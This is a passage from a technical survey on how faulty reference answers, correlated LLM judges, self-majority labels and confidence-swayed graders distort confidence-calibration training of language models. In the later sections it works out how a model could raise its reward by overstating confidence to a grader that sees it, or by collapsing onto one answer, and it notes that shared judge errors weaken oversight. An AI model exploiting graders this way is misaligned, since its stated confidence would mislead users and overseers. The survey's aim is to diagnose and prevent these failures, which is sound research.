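The models seem to have been about as confident after the corrections as before. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. For GPT-5.2 on the revised questions, this sum is 77% before the corrections and 80% after them, so the labels changed much more than the confidence did. A confidence reward based on the original references would have favoured an average confidence of about 14% on these questions, although GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right after the revision.

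On the whole exam, though, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell only from 45 to 36. Bad references account for about a fifth of the original error, and most of the overconfidence appears to be real.

The improvement on the revised questions may be somewhat overstated. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between models and references to help find faulty questions, and let models propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the corrected references could still be biased towards answers that models tend to give. The revisions also clarified some of the problems, so part of the gain comes from clearer questions.

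#### The TriviaQA audit

In a smaller test on more ordinary questions, Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions and had each model state its confidence with each answer. Neither model received confidence training for the study. The researchers then read every answer that the matching rule had rejected and re-marked four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's as correct. They also dropped one question, on the origin of French fries, because the answer is disputed.

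| Model | Accuracy before the audit | Accuracy after | AUROC after | Real errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 86% | 90.9% | 0.956 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 91.9% | 0.937 | 8 |

The audit removed about a third of the apparent errors (5 of 14 for DeepSeek and 4 of 12 for Sonnet). Most of the examples Meyer and colleagues describe are wording mismatches, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell", so wrong reference answers explain only part of the change.

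Meyer and colleagues write that the corrections substantially improved apparent calibration, but they do not report AUROC before the audit. The formula for random label errors gives a rough estimate of it. Excluding the disputed question, 9 of DeepSeek's 13 rejected answers were really wrong, which would reduce an AUROC of 0.956 to about 0.82. The same calculation gives about 0.82 for Sonnet. The actual values depend on how confident the models were in the few restored answers.

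Even the audited values are uncertain because there are so few errors. Each of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers determines a ninth of its AUROC, so a new verdict on one of them could change the result by up to 0.11. The audit also left out the accepted answers, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference would still count as correct.

### Training on a model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang studied bad references in training for accuracy, not confidence. They started from a set of mathematics problems whose references another team had replaced with Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers marked wrong. When they checked 20 of these answers, 8 were correct, because the original references had left out valid answers and the checker had missed equivalent forms. A fuller check with GPT-5 models and manual review removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

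They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mixtures of right and wrong references. Average accuracy fell with each increase in the share of wrong ones:

- With 10% wrong references, it was 1.5 points lower than with clean data.
- With 50%, five modified training algorithms all ended between 3.1 and 7.3 points below the clean run, and none clearly beat plain GRPO.
- With 100%, the average loss was 9.8 points. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

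One of the five algorithms corrects the reward using the grader's error rates. Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates, and it still did not help consistently. Nor did it help consistently with the natural errors in BIRD. Training on the original 600 questions left five models 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than training on the corrected versions. With the correction algorithm, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points.

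#### How these errors differ from random flips

In some ways a bad reference does less harm than a flipped reward. Flipping a question's rewards makes the grader accept every wrong answer, whereas a bad reference makes it accept only one. This may be why the runs with 50% wrong references ended only a few points behind, while Lv and colleagues saw no learning with 50% flips. The base models also differed, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already good at mathematics.

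But in Zhu and Kang's data, the only wrong answer accepted was one the model was likely to give. When all the references were wrong, the model's average reward was 149% higher than with clean data, because matching its own mistakes was easier than solving the problems. Its outputs also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop".

A confidence reward would also raise the model's confidence in the mistake. If half of the references for some type of question contain the model's usual mistake, the correct answer and the mistake are each accepted half of the time. The best confidence is then 0.5 for both, so it can't be used to tell which is right. If the bad references were unrelated to the model's mistakes, the correct answer would still get 0.5, but the mistake would get a confidence near 0. Zhu and Kang's data is close to a worst case in this respect. Human slips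 will match a model's mistakes less often, but popular misconceptions and references written by a similar model could match them quite often.

A bad reference also causes the same grading error every time its question appears. If a trainer instead flips labels at random each time, the errors average out and the model learns the acceptance rate. With a bad reference, a model that sees the question often enough could memorise the error and learn a confidence near 0 for the correct answer. On new questions, the model can only use what it has learned about the topic or type of question, so tests on new questions would miss some of the damage.

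Correcting stated confidences with an average error rate fails for a related reason. In the example where all the bad references are in one topic, the average false negative rate is 5%, so the correction divides each stated confidence by 0.95. This gives 0.78 in the affected topic, where the true probability is 0.99, and an impossible 1.04 elsewhere.

### Questions with several defensible answers

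Some questions have no single right answer. If an equation has two solutions and either will do, the reference should list both, and a model that is sure of one of them can rightly state a confidence near 1. Zhu and Kang found that 9.0% of the problems in their original data had incomplete references. It's harder to decide what the label should be when competent people disagree.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that calibrating a classifier to majority-vote labels can worsen its calibration against individual labels. Their artificial dataset has one ambiguous group of examples, in which 70% of the individual labels are for one class and 30% are for another. The majority label is always the first class. Temperature scaling fitted to the majority labels lowered a classifier's ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised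 its ECE against individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%, because it pushed confidence towards 1 in the ambiguous group as well.

The same problem appeared in ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged how the sentences in each of 3,113 pairs are related, for example whether one follows from the other. The table gives ECE against individual human labels for two classifiers that Tao and colleagues recalibrated in several ways.

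| Labels used for recalibration | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 36.0% |
| Majority label | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Majority label, more flexible method | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| All human labels | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| One randomly drawn human label per pair | 2.8% | 3.2% |

The more flexible method did worse because it fitted the wrong target more closely. A single random label per pair worked about as well as all 100. One label does not directly show how much people disagreed on that pair, but the random labels still have the right frequencies across many pairs.

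These experiments adjusted classifiers after training, but the same reasoning applies to a Brier or logarithmic reward. Suppose 70% of experts would accept an answer. If a majority vote supplies the reference, the answer always matches and the best confidence is 1. If one expert chosen at random supplies it, the best confidence is 0.7. A majority reference therefore makes the model overconfident in disputed answers, while the bad references in the opening example made it underconfident in correct ones. Under RLCR, training would still favor the majority's answer if a random expert supplied the label, because an answer with a 70% chance of acceptance earns 0.49 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

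A confidence of 0.7 would still measure agreement among experts, and the majority could be wrong. Agreement may be the best available target for a question of taste or interpretation, but for a factual question that better evidence could settle, the share of experts who accept an answer is only a rough guide to the probability that it is true.

Auditors usually set disputed questions aside, as Meyer and colleagues did with the question about French fries and Zhai and colleagues did with 689 HLE questions. This makes accuracy easier to interpret, but it also removes the questions on which a model should give middling confidence no matter how much it knows. A model that gives near-certain confidence on every disputed question could therefore look well calibrated on the cleaned set.

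## Judges that share the model's mistakes

An LLM judge without a reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training. It probably learned from much the same text as the model it grades. The two will therefore share some false beliefs, and the judge will accept wrong answers that express them.

Shared mistakes distort confidence more than their number suggests, because they fall on answers the model is sure of. Suppose a model is sure of 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and unsure of another 1,000, 400 of them right. A judge accepts every correct answer and 100 of the 700 wrong ones. The table gives the confidence that would maximise expected reward in each group.

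| Wrong answers the judge accepts | Sure answers | Unsure answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 100, spread evenly over all wrong answers | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| 100, of which 70 are among the sure answers | 0.97 | 0.43 |

Evenly spread grading errors mostly affect low-confidence answers, which a careful user would check anyway. When the judge shares the model's mistakes, a user who relies on the high-confidence answers expects 3 errors in 100 and gets 10. The earlier misconception, with a true probability of 0.1 and a trained confidence of 0.815, is an extreme case of this problem.

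If a judge shares a model's false belief, further training with that judge would not correct the model's confidence in it. Only rejections could lower that confidence, and the judge would accept answers based on the belief. A second judge with the same belief would accept them too, so its labels would make the model look well calibrated.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but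 so did pairs of accurate models with no known connection.

The overlap was larger still on questions about Colombian law, where *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The cause doesn't matter for grading, because a judge that mistakes the plausible option for the correct answer will also accept it from the model.

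Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. They compared 130 models using a measure that corrects for accuracy:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so a measure of similarity needs to correct for it. After this correction, more accurate models were still more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers.

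#### Why more judges add little

If judges made independent errors, a panel would soon outvote any one judge's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this by having nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

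The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. For k judges with an average error correlation r, the equivalent number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one pair. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Its majority verdict was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

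People disagreed about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli estimates that this kind of difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of how far the panel falls short of independent voting. The result for Colombian law was similar. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer.

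Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors overlapped most among the best judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At an error rate of about 8%, a second judge would therefore repeat roughly 60% of the first one's errors, and an audit that relied on it would miss those errors.

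Weaker open models' errors correlated far less with those of the frontier judges, at only 0.07. But these models were right only about two thirds of the time, so most of their objections to a frontier judge's verdict would be mistaken. Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues had judges mark answers as right or wrong, so the exact numbers may not apply to correctness labels.

### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

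Kim and colleagues also had each model judge the others, using its own answers as the labels. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

In an invented example, a judge gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and accepts any answer that matches its own. The model improves during training, but at first it gets 700 right, and both are wrong on 150 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 150, the judge accepts 90 of the model's 300 wrong answers (ρ+ = 0.30) and rejects 50 of its 700 correct ones (ρ− = 0.07).

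After training, the model gets 900 questions right, and the model and the judge are both wrong on 80. The judge now accepts 48 of 100 wrong answers and rejects 120 of 900 correct ones, so ρ+ is 0.48 and ρ− is 0.13. Both rates have risen even though the judge hasn't changed, because the model has stopped making most of the mistakes the judge could catch.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested fixed judges on answers from weaker and stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report from it that as the answering model got stronger, the share of wrong answers rejected by a judge without a reference fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so ρ+, the share it accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. If the 0.83 acceptance rate and the 49.0% rejection rate both held for one strong model, a confidence reward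 would be highest when the model stated about 0.5 confidence in answers it was rightly certain of on the hardest problems, and over 0.8 in its average wrong answer. However, the study compares different models and does not follow one model through training.

Error rates also vary by subject. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested two judges on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges had no answer key and assessed whether Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the correct option.

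| Subject | Mistral Large, ρ+ | Mistral Large, ρ− | Gemma 4 31B, ρ+ | Gemma 4 31B, ρ− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.1% | 5.3% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| Biology | 60.5% | 1.2% | 44.7% | 2.5% |
| Law | 65.8% | 15.8% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Engineering | 20.4% | 35.0% | 8.5% | 48.8% |

In law, Mistral Large accepted about 70% of the answers, but only 31% were right. A confidence reward based on these labels would favour an average confidence of 0.70. Gemma 4 31B also accepted too many answers in law, but in engineering it rejected nearly half of the correct ones and accepted few wrong ones. Its labels would make a model overconfident in law and underconfident in engineering. In engineering, Mistral Large wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected, so its labels would leave the average confidence about right.

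#### Self-preference

A judge may rate its own answers, or those of similar models, too highly. Goel and colleagues tested for this bias with nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The researchers used the chosen options to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Each judge then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer.

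All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after correcting for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had higher multiple-choice accuracy (51% versus 41%). If these accuracies also hold for the free-text answers, the judge accepted at least 50% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 32% of Llama's.

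These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. Individual pairs can also go against the trend. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Gemma 4 31B accepted 67% of Gemma 3 12B's biology answers when 77% were right, and 78% of Qwen's when 72% were right. Mistral Large made the same mistake, so the cause is probably something in Gemma 3's biology answers. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a weak safeguard, and a judge from the same family is not always lenient.

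### Judges with a reference answer

A good reference answer makes the judge's task much easier, because the judge only has to recognise whether two answers mean the same thing. Judges can do this well. They agreed with people more than overlap measures did in Santilli and colleagues' comparison, and GPT-4o came close to human annotators on mathematics answers.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, found almost no errors by their judge. The models they tested could answer a question, call it unanswerable or say it was too hard for them. When a model answered, the judge compared the answer with the reference and replied yes or no. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen outputs from three models and disagreed with the judge only once, over a long paraphrase.

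The judge graded only some of those 100 outputs, because the others contained no answer, and even one error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. Still, the result is a strong reason not to worry too much about judges. If a judge accepted 1% of wrong answers and rejected 1% of correct ones, and these errors were random, the best confidence would shift by at most one percentage point.

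Other judges that are given a reference answer do much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model used as a checker on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.5. On general questions, a model-based checker had an AUROC of 0.69 against human labels, which corresponds to a J of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the rule-based grader on the same kind of question. When a model was trained for accuracy, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made it worse than before training, while judges at 92% or more improved it.

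Difficult subject matter can't fully explain the contrast, because Ren and colleagues included olympiad mathematics in their questions. They also required exactly one boxed final answer, which makes the comparison easy, and told the judge to match strictly. The judge's strength also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy as judges on difficult items, while the best systems lose 8.

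#### When a judge overrules the reference

A judge may also disregard the reference answer it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges graded less accurately by the replacements than by the originals. The difference almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own answer. The judges could therefore follow a changed reference, and failed mainly when it contradicted their own answers.

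Overruling the reference sometimes helps. A judge that knows how many Grand Slam titles Jimmy Connors won would rightly accept "eight" despite the wrong TriviaQA reference. But when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, overruling it lets through mistakes that the judge shares with the model. Suppose the judge in the misconception example had a correct reference but ignored it one time in five. Then ρ+ would be 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the best confidence would fall from 0.815 to 0.275. The reference would prevent most of the harm, but the confidence would still be nearly three times the true probability of 0.1.

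A judge has more to work out when it is given a source text instead of a reference answer. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about well-known people and gave Claude Sonnet 5 the Wikipedia articles to check them against. Claude marked 20 claims as contradicted by the article, and the researchers overturned 15 of these verdicts by hand. They reviewed only the claims marked as contradicted, which is a good way to find false negatives but can't reveal false claims that both models believed. Finding those shared mistakes requires an audit of accepted answers.

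There is little evidence on how the error rates of judges with a reference answer change during training. The closest measurement that Gupta and Joshi report is for medical answers that a judge scored against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. The weak judge's false positive rate on a fixed set of medical answers was only 10.3%, so a test before training would have been too optimistic. That figure came from comparing the judge with a panel of frontier models, which would not reveal mistakes that the panel shared with the judge.

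The answer a strong judge would give on its own has little effect on its grading when the reference is correct and the response's final answer is clearly marked. It has more effect when it differs from the reference, or when the judge has to work something out before it can compare the response with the reference. People and trained models can also manipulate some judges into accepting wrong answers.

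### Models graded by their own majority vote

Some methods use the model's own most common answer as the label, so they need neither a reference nor a separate judge. The model answers each question many times, and every response that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. The model and its grader then share all their mistakes, since whatever the model says most often counts as correct.

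Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of these labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered. When a label is correct, every reward is right, so the wrong rewards (8% of the total) all fall on the 63% of questions with a wrong label, where they make up about 13% of the rewards (0.08/0.63). On those questions, a reward is wrong only if the response gives the popular wrong answer, which gets 1, or the correct answer, which gets 0. The other 87% of responses give some different wrong answer and correctly get 0.

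Training gradually removes this scatter by making the most common answer even more common. When that answer is wrong, more and more wrong responses are rewarded. Once all responses to each question agree, the share of correct rewards equals the share of correct labels. In one run that Gupta and Joshi report, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% over about 260 steps, even though the model's reward kept rising.

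Training a model to match its own most common answer can still improve accuracy for a time, because that answer is often better than the model's average response. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. In another study, all the self-generated rewards eventually led to collapse on full-sized training sets, even the most stable ones by about 1,000 steps. In a further study, three models' average accuracy stayed flat or rose even though together they stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

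#### What majority labels would do to confidence

The 37% matters more than the 92% for confidence training. The most common answer always gets the label 1, so a model that can recognise that answer does best by stating a confidence of 1, even though such answers are right only 37% of the time. Most of the correct rewards went to scattered wrong answers, for which the best confidence is near 0.

If the model cannot tell which answer is most common, the best confidence is the answer's chance of winning the vote. Suppose the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. The first answer wins a vote among nine further responses with probability 0.73, and a vote among 65 with probability about 0.95. A larger vote brings confidence in the first answer closer to 1 without making that answer more likely to be true.

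Under RLCR, the model could also change the outcome of the vote. Its expected reward is at most s², so it would earn the highest possible reward by always giving the same answer with full confidence. Its ECE against its own majority labels would then be 0, even if every answer was wrong. This follows from the formula, but only an experiment could show how quickly a real model would reach this point.

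Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained stated confidence on how often a model's repeated answers matched the reference. Self-consistency usually means how often the answers agree with each other. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the confidence target for each question was 5% if no answers matched, 95% if all ten did, and an intermediate value otherwise. A mistake that the model repeated ten times therefore got a target of 5%, whereas majority-vote labels would have counted it as correct. The training was supervised and used no reward.

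The pre-registered plan used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. Nearly all the targets were then close to 95%. On new questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The experiment failed under the rules Cacioli had set in advance.

An unplanned second run used all 2,000 questions and reached an AUROC of 0.774. Training on randomly shuffled targets gave 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. But the model now almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it gave 5% confidence and 77.1% of those it gave 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy again fell well below its starting value, to 49.7%.

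The failed run suggests that majority-vote labels would also leave the model with no examples of when to be unsure, because they would give its most common answer a high target on every question. That answer was wrong on 893 of the 2,000 questions, so this time many of the high targets would be false. Using the degree of agreement as the target would be better, because scattered answers would get low confidence, but mistakes that the model makes every time would still get high confidence.

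Meyer and colleagues used their three extra answers to each TriviaQA question to measure how well agreement alone separates right answers from wrong ones. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5, far below the AUROC of the confidence these models stated without special training. Claude repeated two of its eight errors in all three extra answers, and DeepSeek repeated its errors even more often. Training these models to state their agreement rate would probably make their confidence less informative, although this is quite uncertain because there were so few errors.

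Agreement also depends on a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that common rules often get this wrong. A standard text-similarity model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact. A model that tests whether one sentence follows from another gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length. The researchers trained their own comparison model, which raised the average AUROC of agreement-based scores from 0.68, for the best existing method, to 0.76. Their model makes agreement easier to measure, but it can't expose a mistake that the language model repeats in every answer.

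## Judges swayed by how confident an answer sounds

Confidence training works as intended only if the grader judges the answer alone. But graders sometimes also see phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or the confidence score. If confident wording sways the grader, its verdict partly reflects the confidence it is supposed to test.

### Expressions of doubt in graded answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured this effect with a benchmark called EMBER. Its question-answering part contains 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, all with human verdicts. Half answer TriviaQA questions and half answer questions from Google searches. The researchers had GPT-4o add common phrases of certainty or doubt to each answer, and people checked the wording. Five LLM judges, given the reference answers, graded the answers with and without these phrases.

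The table shows how many of GPT-4's answers each judge accepted. The figures for wrong answers are 100% minus the reported accuracy and are based on only 156 answers.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, with certainty | Correct, with doubt | Wrong, plain | Wrong, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
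| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

The smallest judge rejected more than half of the correct answers when they included an expression of doubt. Larger judges were mostly steadier, but GPT-4o still lost 19 points, while GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient. Adding phrases of certainty didn't help, and some judges accepted fewer answers that contained them, so a plain statement was usually the safest wording.

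When answers expressed doubt, Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell by 47 percentage points for right answers and 40 for wrong ones. J, the gap between the two rates, fell only from 0.42 to 0.35. If every answer contained a hedge, an accuracy reward would lose little, but a confidence reward would lose much more.

Human graders given the same reference answers were almost unaffected by how confident an answer sounded. Three annotators graded 100 answers in each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and certain versions and 87.0% for the doubtful one, a difference of one verdict in 300.

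The human annotators also saw the added phrases and still graded the content, though some of these phrases arguably change the answer. For example, EMBER uses "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which sounds close to a refusal, and a strict judge might reasonably treat it as one.

Having a reference answer seems to make some judges less swayed by expressed doubt. In another part of EMBER, judges pick the better of two responses to an instruction, with no reference answer. When only the correct response contained doubt, Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 72.0%, a much larger drop than in question answering. GPT-4o's fell only from 93.3% to 88.3%. Changing the judges' instructions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

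#### Useless confidence can look informative

A judge with this bias also distorts the evaluation of confidence. Suppose a model adds doubt to a random half of its answers, and 60% of the answers in each half are correct. The doubt carries no information about correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. At the acceptance rates in the table, Llama-3-8B would accept 78% of the plain answers and 34% of the doubtful ones, giving a measured AUROC of 0.73. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the measured AUROC would be 0.53.

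### Newer judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 judges, several from 2025, on pairs of responses that people had ranked. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each pair so that the worse response sounded assertive and the better one did not, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 5.9% of its correct verdicts, o4-mini 10.3%, DeepSeek-R1 11.6% and Qwen3-8B 17.7%. The older GPT-3.5-turbo changed 35.3%. Models fine-tuned for judging ranged from 6.3% to 68.4%, with Prometheus-7B the highest. The bias has therefore become much weaker in strong general models, but a trainer who picks a small or specialised judge to save money could still get a strongly biased one.

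For the strongest judges, part of the remaining effect is probably ordinary inconsistency. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. However, Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better response. They meant this filter to remove rewrites that had changed the content, but it would also have removed those that misled a strong judge.

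The test used pairs of general responses without reference answers, so its percentages are not error rates for correctness labels. Repeating EMBER's question-answering test with current judges would be more useful for confidence training.

### When acceptance depends on the stated confidence

In the earlier sections, the acceptance probability s did not depend on the model's choice of q. If the grader sees q, s becomes a function of it, written s(q). The proof by Damani and colleagues then no longer applies, because its first step assumes that the expected correctness bonus is the same for every q.

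What a model should state in this case follows from the RLCR reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty. The condition is derived here and is not an experimental finding. Replacing s with s(q) in the expected reward gives

s(q)² − (q − s(q))² = 2q·s(q) − q².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = s(q) + q·s′(q),

where s′(q) is the slope, that is, how quickly acceptance rises with stated confidence. If the slope is zero, the best confidence is s, as before. If it is positive, the best confidence is higher than the chance of acceptance. Overstating makes the Brier penalty worse, but it also raises the chance of earning the correctness bonus.

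A judge with s(q) = 0.5 + 0.1q accepts an answer 50% of the time at confidence 0 and 60% of the time at confidence 1. The condition becomes q = 0.5 + 0.2q, so the model states 0.625, but the judge accepts the answer only 56.25% of the time at that confidence. An honest forecast would be q = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, where the stated confidence equals the acceptance rate.

The effect grows quickly with the slope. The table keeps the acceptance rate at confidence 0 fixed at 0.5.

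| Slope of s(q) | Best confidence under RLCR | Acceptance at that confidence | Value where confidence equals acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

At a slope of 0.25, the model earns the most reward by always claiming certainty for these answers, although the judge rejects a quarter of them. But the incentive is weak for small slopes. At a slope of 0.1, the expected reward is 0.3125 for stating 0.625 and 0.3086 for the honest value, so a real training run might not reach the optimum.

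The Brier score is no longer proper even without the correctness bonus. Its expected penalty is (q − s(q))² + s(q)(1 − s(q)), and the second term is now something the model can influence. It shrinks as acceptance moves away from one half, so the model gains by making the verdict more predictable. The best confidence satisfies

q = s(q) + (q − ½)·s′(q).

For the judge with slope 0.1, this gives a confidence of 0.5625 and an acceptance rate of 0.556. The gap between them is a tenth of the gap under RLCR, so most of the inflation in this example comes from the correctness bonus. The logarithmic score gives nearly the same confidence, about 0.562.

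Unlike the other grader errors so far, this one would show up in an evaluation that uses the training grader. If a model states a confidence of 0.625 and the grader accepts 56.25% of its answers, the model's ECE is 0.0625 under the grader's labels, provided the grader also sees the confidence during evaluation.

#### Forecasts that influence their outcome

In forecasting theory, a performative prediction is one that affects the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes no such effect, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the outcome.

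Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the prediction has had its effect. The value 0.556 is a fixed point. They prove that the report with the best expected score generally isn't a fixed point, and in their simulations the error often exceeded 5 to 10%.

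They also show that for yes-or-no outcomes, if the prediction's influence is bounded, some scoring rules make the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. A grader's verdict is a yes-or-no outcome, so such a rule could in principle replace the Brier score. But the grader would still accept some answers because of the confidence attached to them. Hiding the confidence from the grader is simpler and removes this influence.

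### Grading the answer without the confidence

The standard recipes already withhold the model's confidence from the grader, at least when it is stated as a number. RLCR puts the answer and the confidence in separate marked fields and gives the grader only the answer. When Damani and colleagues use an LLM judge for evaluation, they also withhold the reasoning, because it could bias the judge. *Rewarding Doubt* likewise applies its matching rule only to the answer.

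In both cases the slope s′(q) is zero, so the best confidence is again s. Other grader errors remain. For example, a judge that shares the model's misconception will accept the wrong answer whether or not a confidence number appears next to it.

Hiding the confidence field matters for RLCR because its evaluation judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is closely related to the judge that EMBER found most sensitive to doubt. Hiding the field does not remove hedges that the model writes in the answer field, though short factual answers leave little room for them.

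#### Confidence expressed in prose

Many users read sentences rather than marked fields, and doubt expressed in a sentence is harder to hide from the grader. Suppose an answer has a 0.4 probability of being correct, and GPT-4o grades it with the error rates from EMBER. GPT-4o would accept the plain version with probability 0.48 and the doubtful version with probability 0.36. On average, a correctness reward would therefore be 0.12 higher for the plain version, and the RLCR reward would be about 0.10 higher (0.48² − 0.36²).

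The model would learn to write an unqualified sentence and put 0.48 in the confidence field. The number would be fairly accurate, but anyone who read only the sentence would find no sign that the answer was probably wrong.

If training holds the answer fixed, the reward cannot remove a hedge, but it does change the model's stated confidence. The model would learn to state 0.36 when the answer is hedged and 0.48 when the same answer is worded plainly. This could happen if Bani-Harouni and colleagues' method were extended, as they suggest, to labels from LLM judges and from reward models trained on human preferences. Their current matching rule has a cruder form of the problem, since a hedge adds words and lowers the overlap with the reference.

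#### Long answers

A single confidence score is of limited use for a long answer. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to score each sentence from 0 to 10, and aims for the scores to match independent checks of the facts. The model should give a false sentence a low score, but is not penalised for the falsehood itself. In one version the model writes the sentences and scores together, and in another it only scores existing text.

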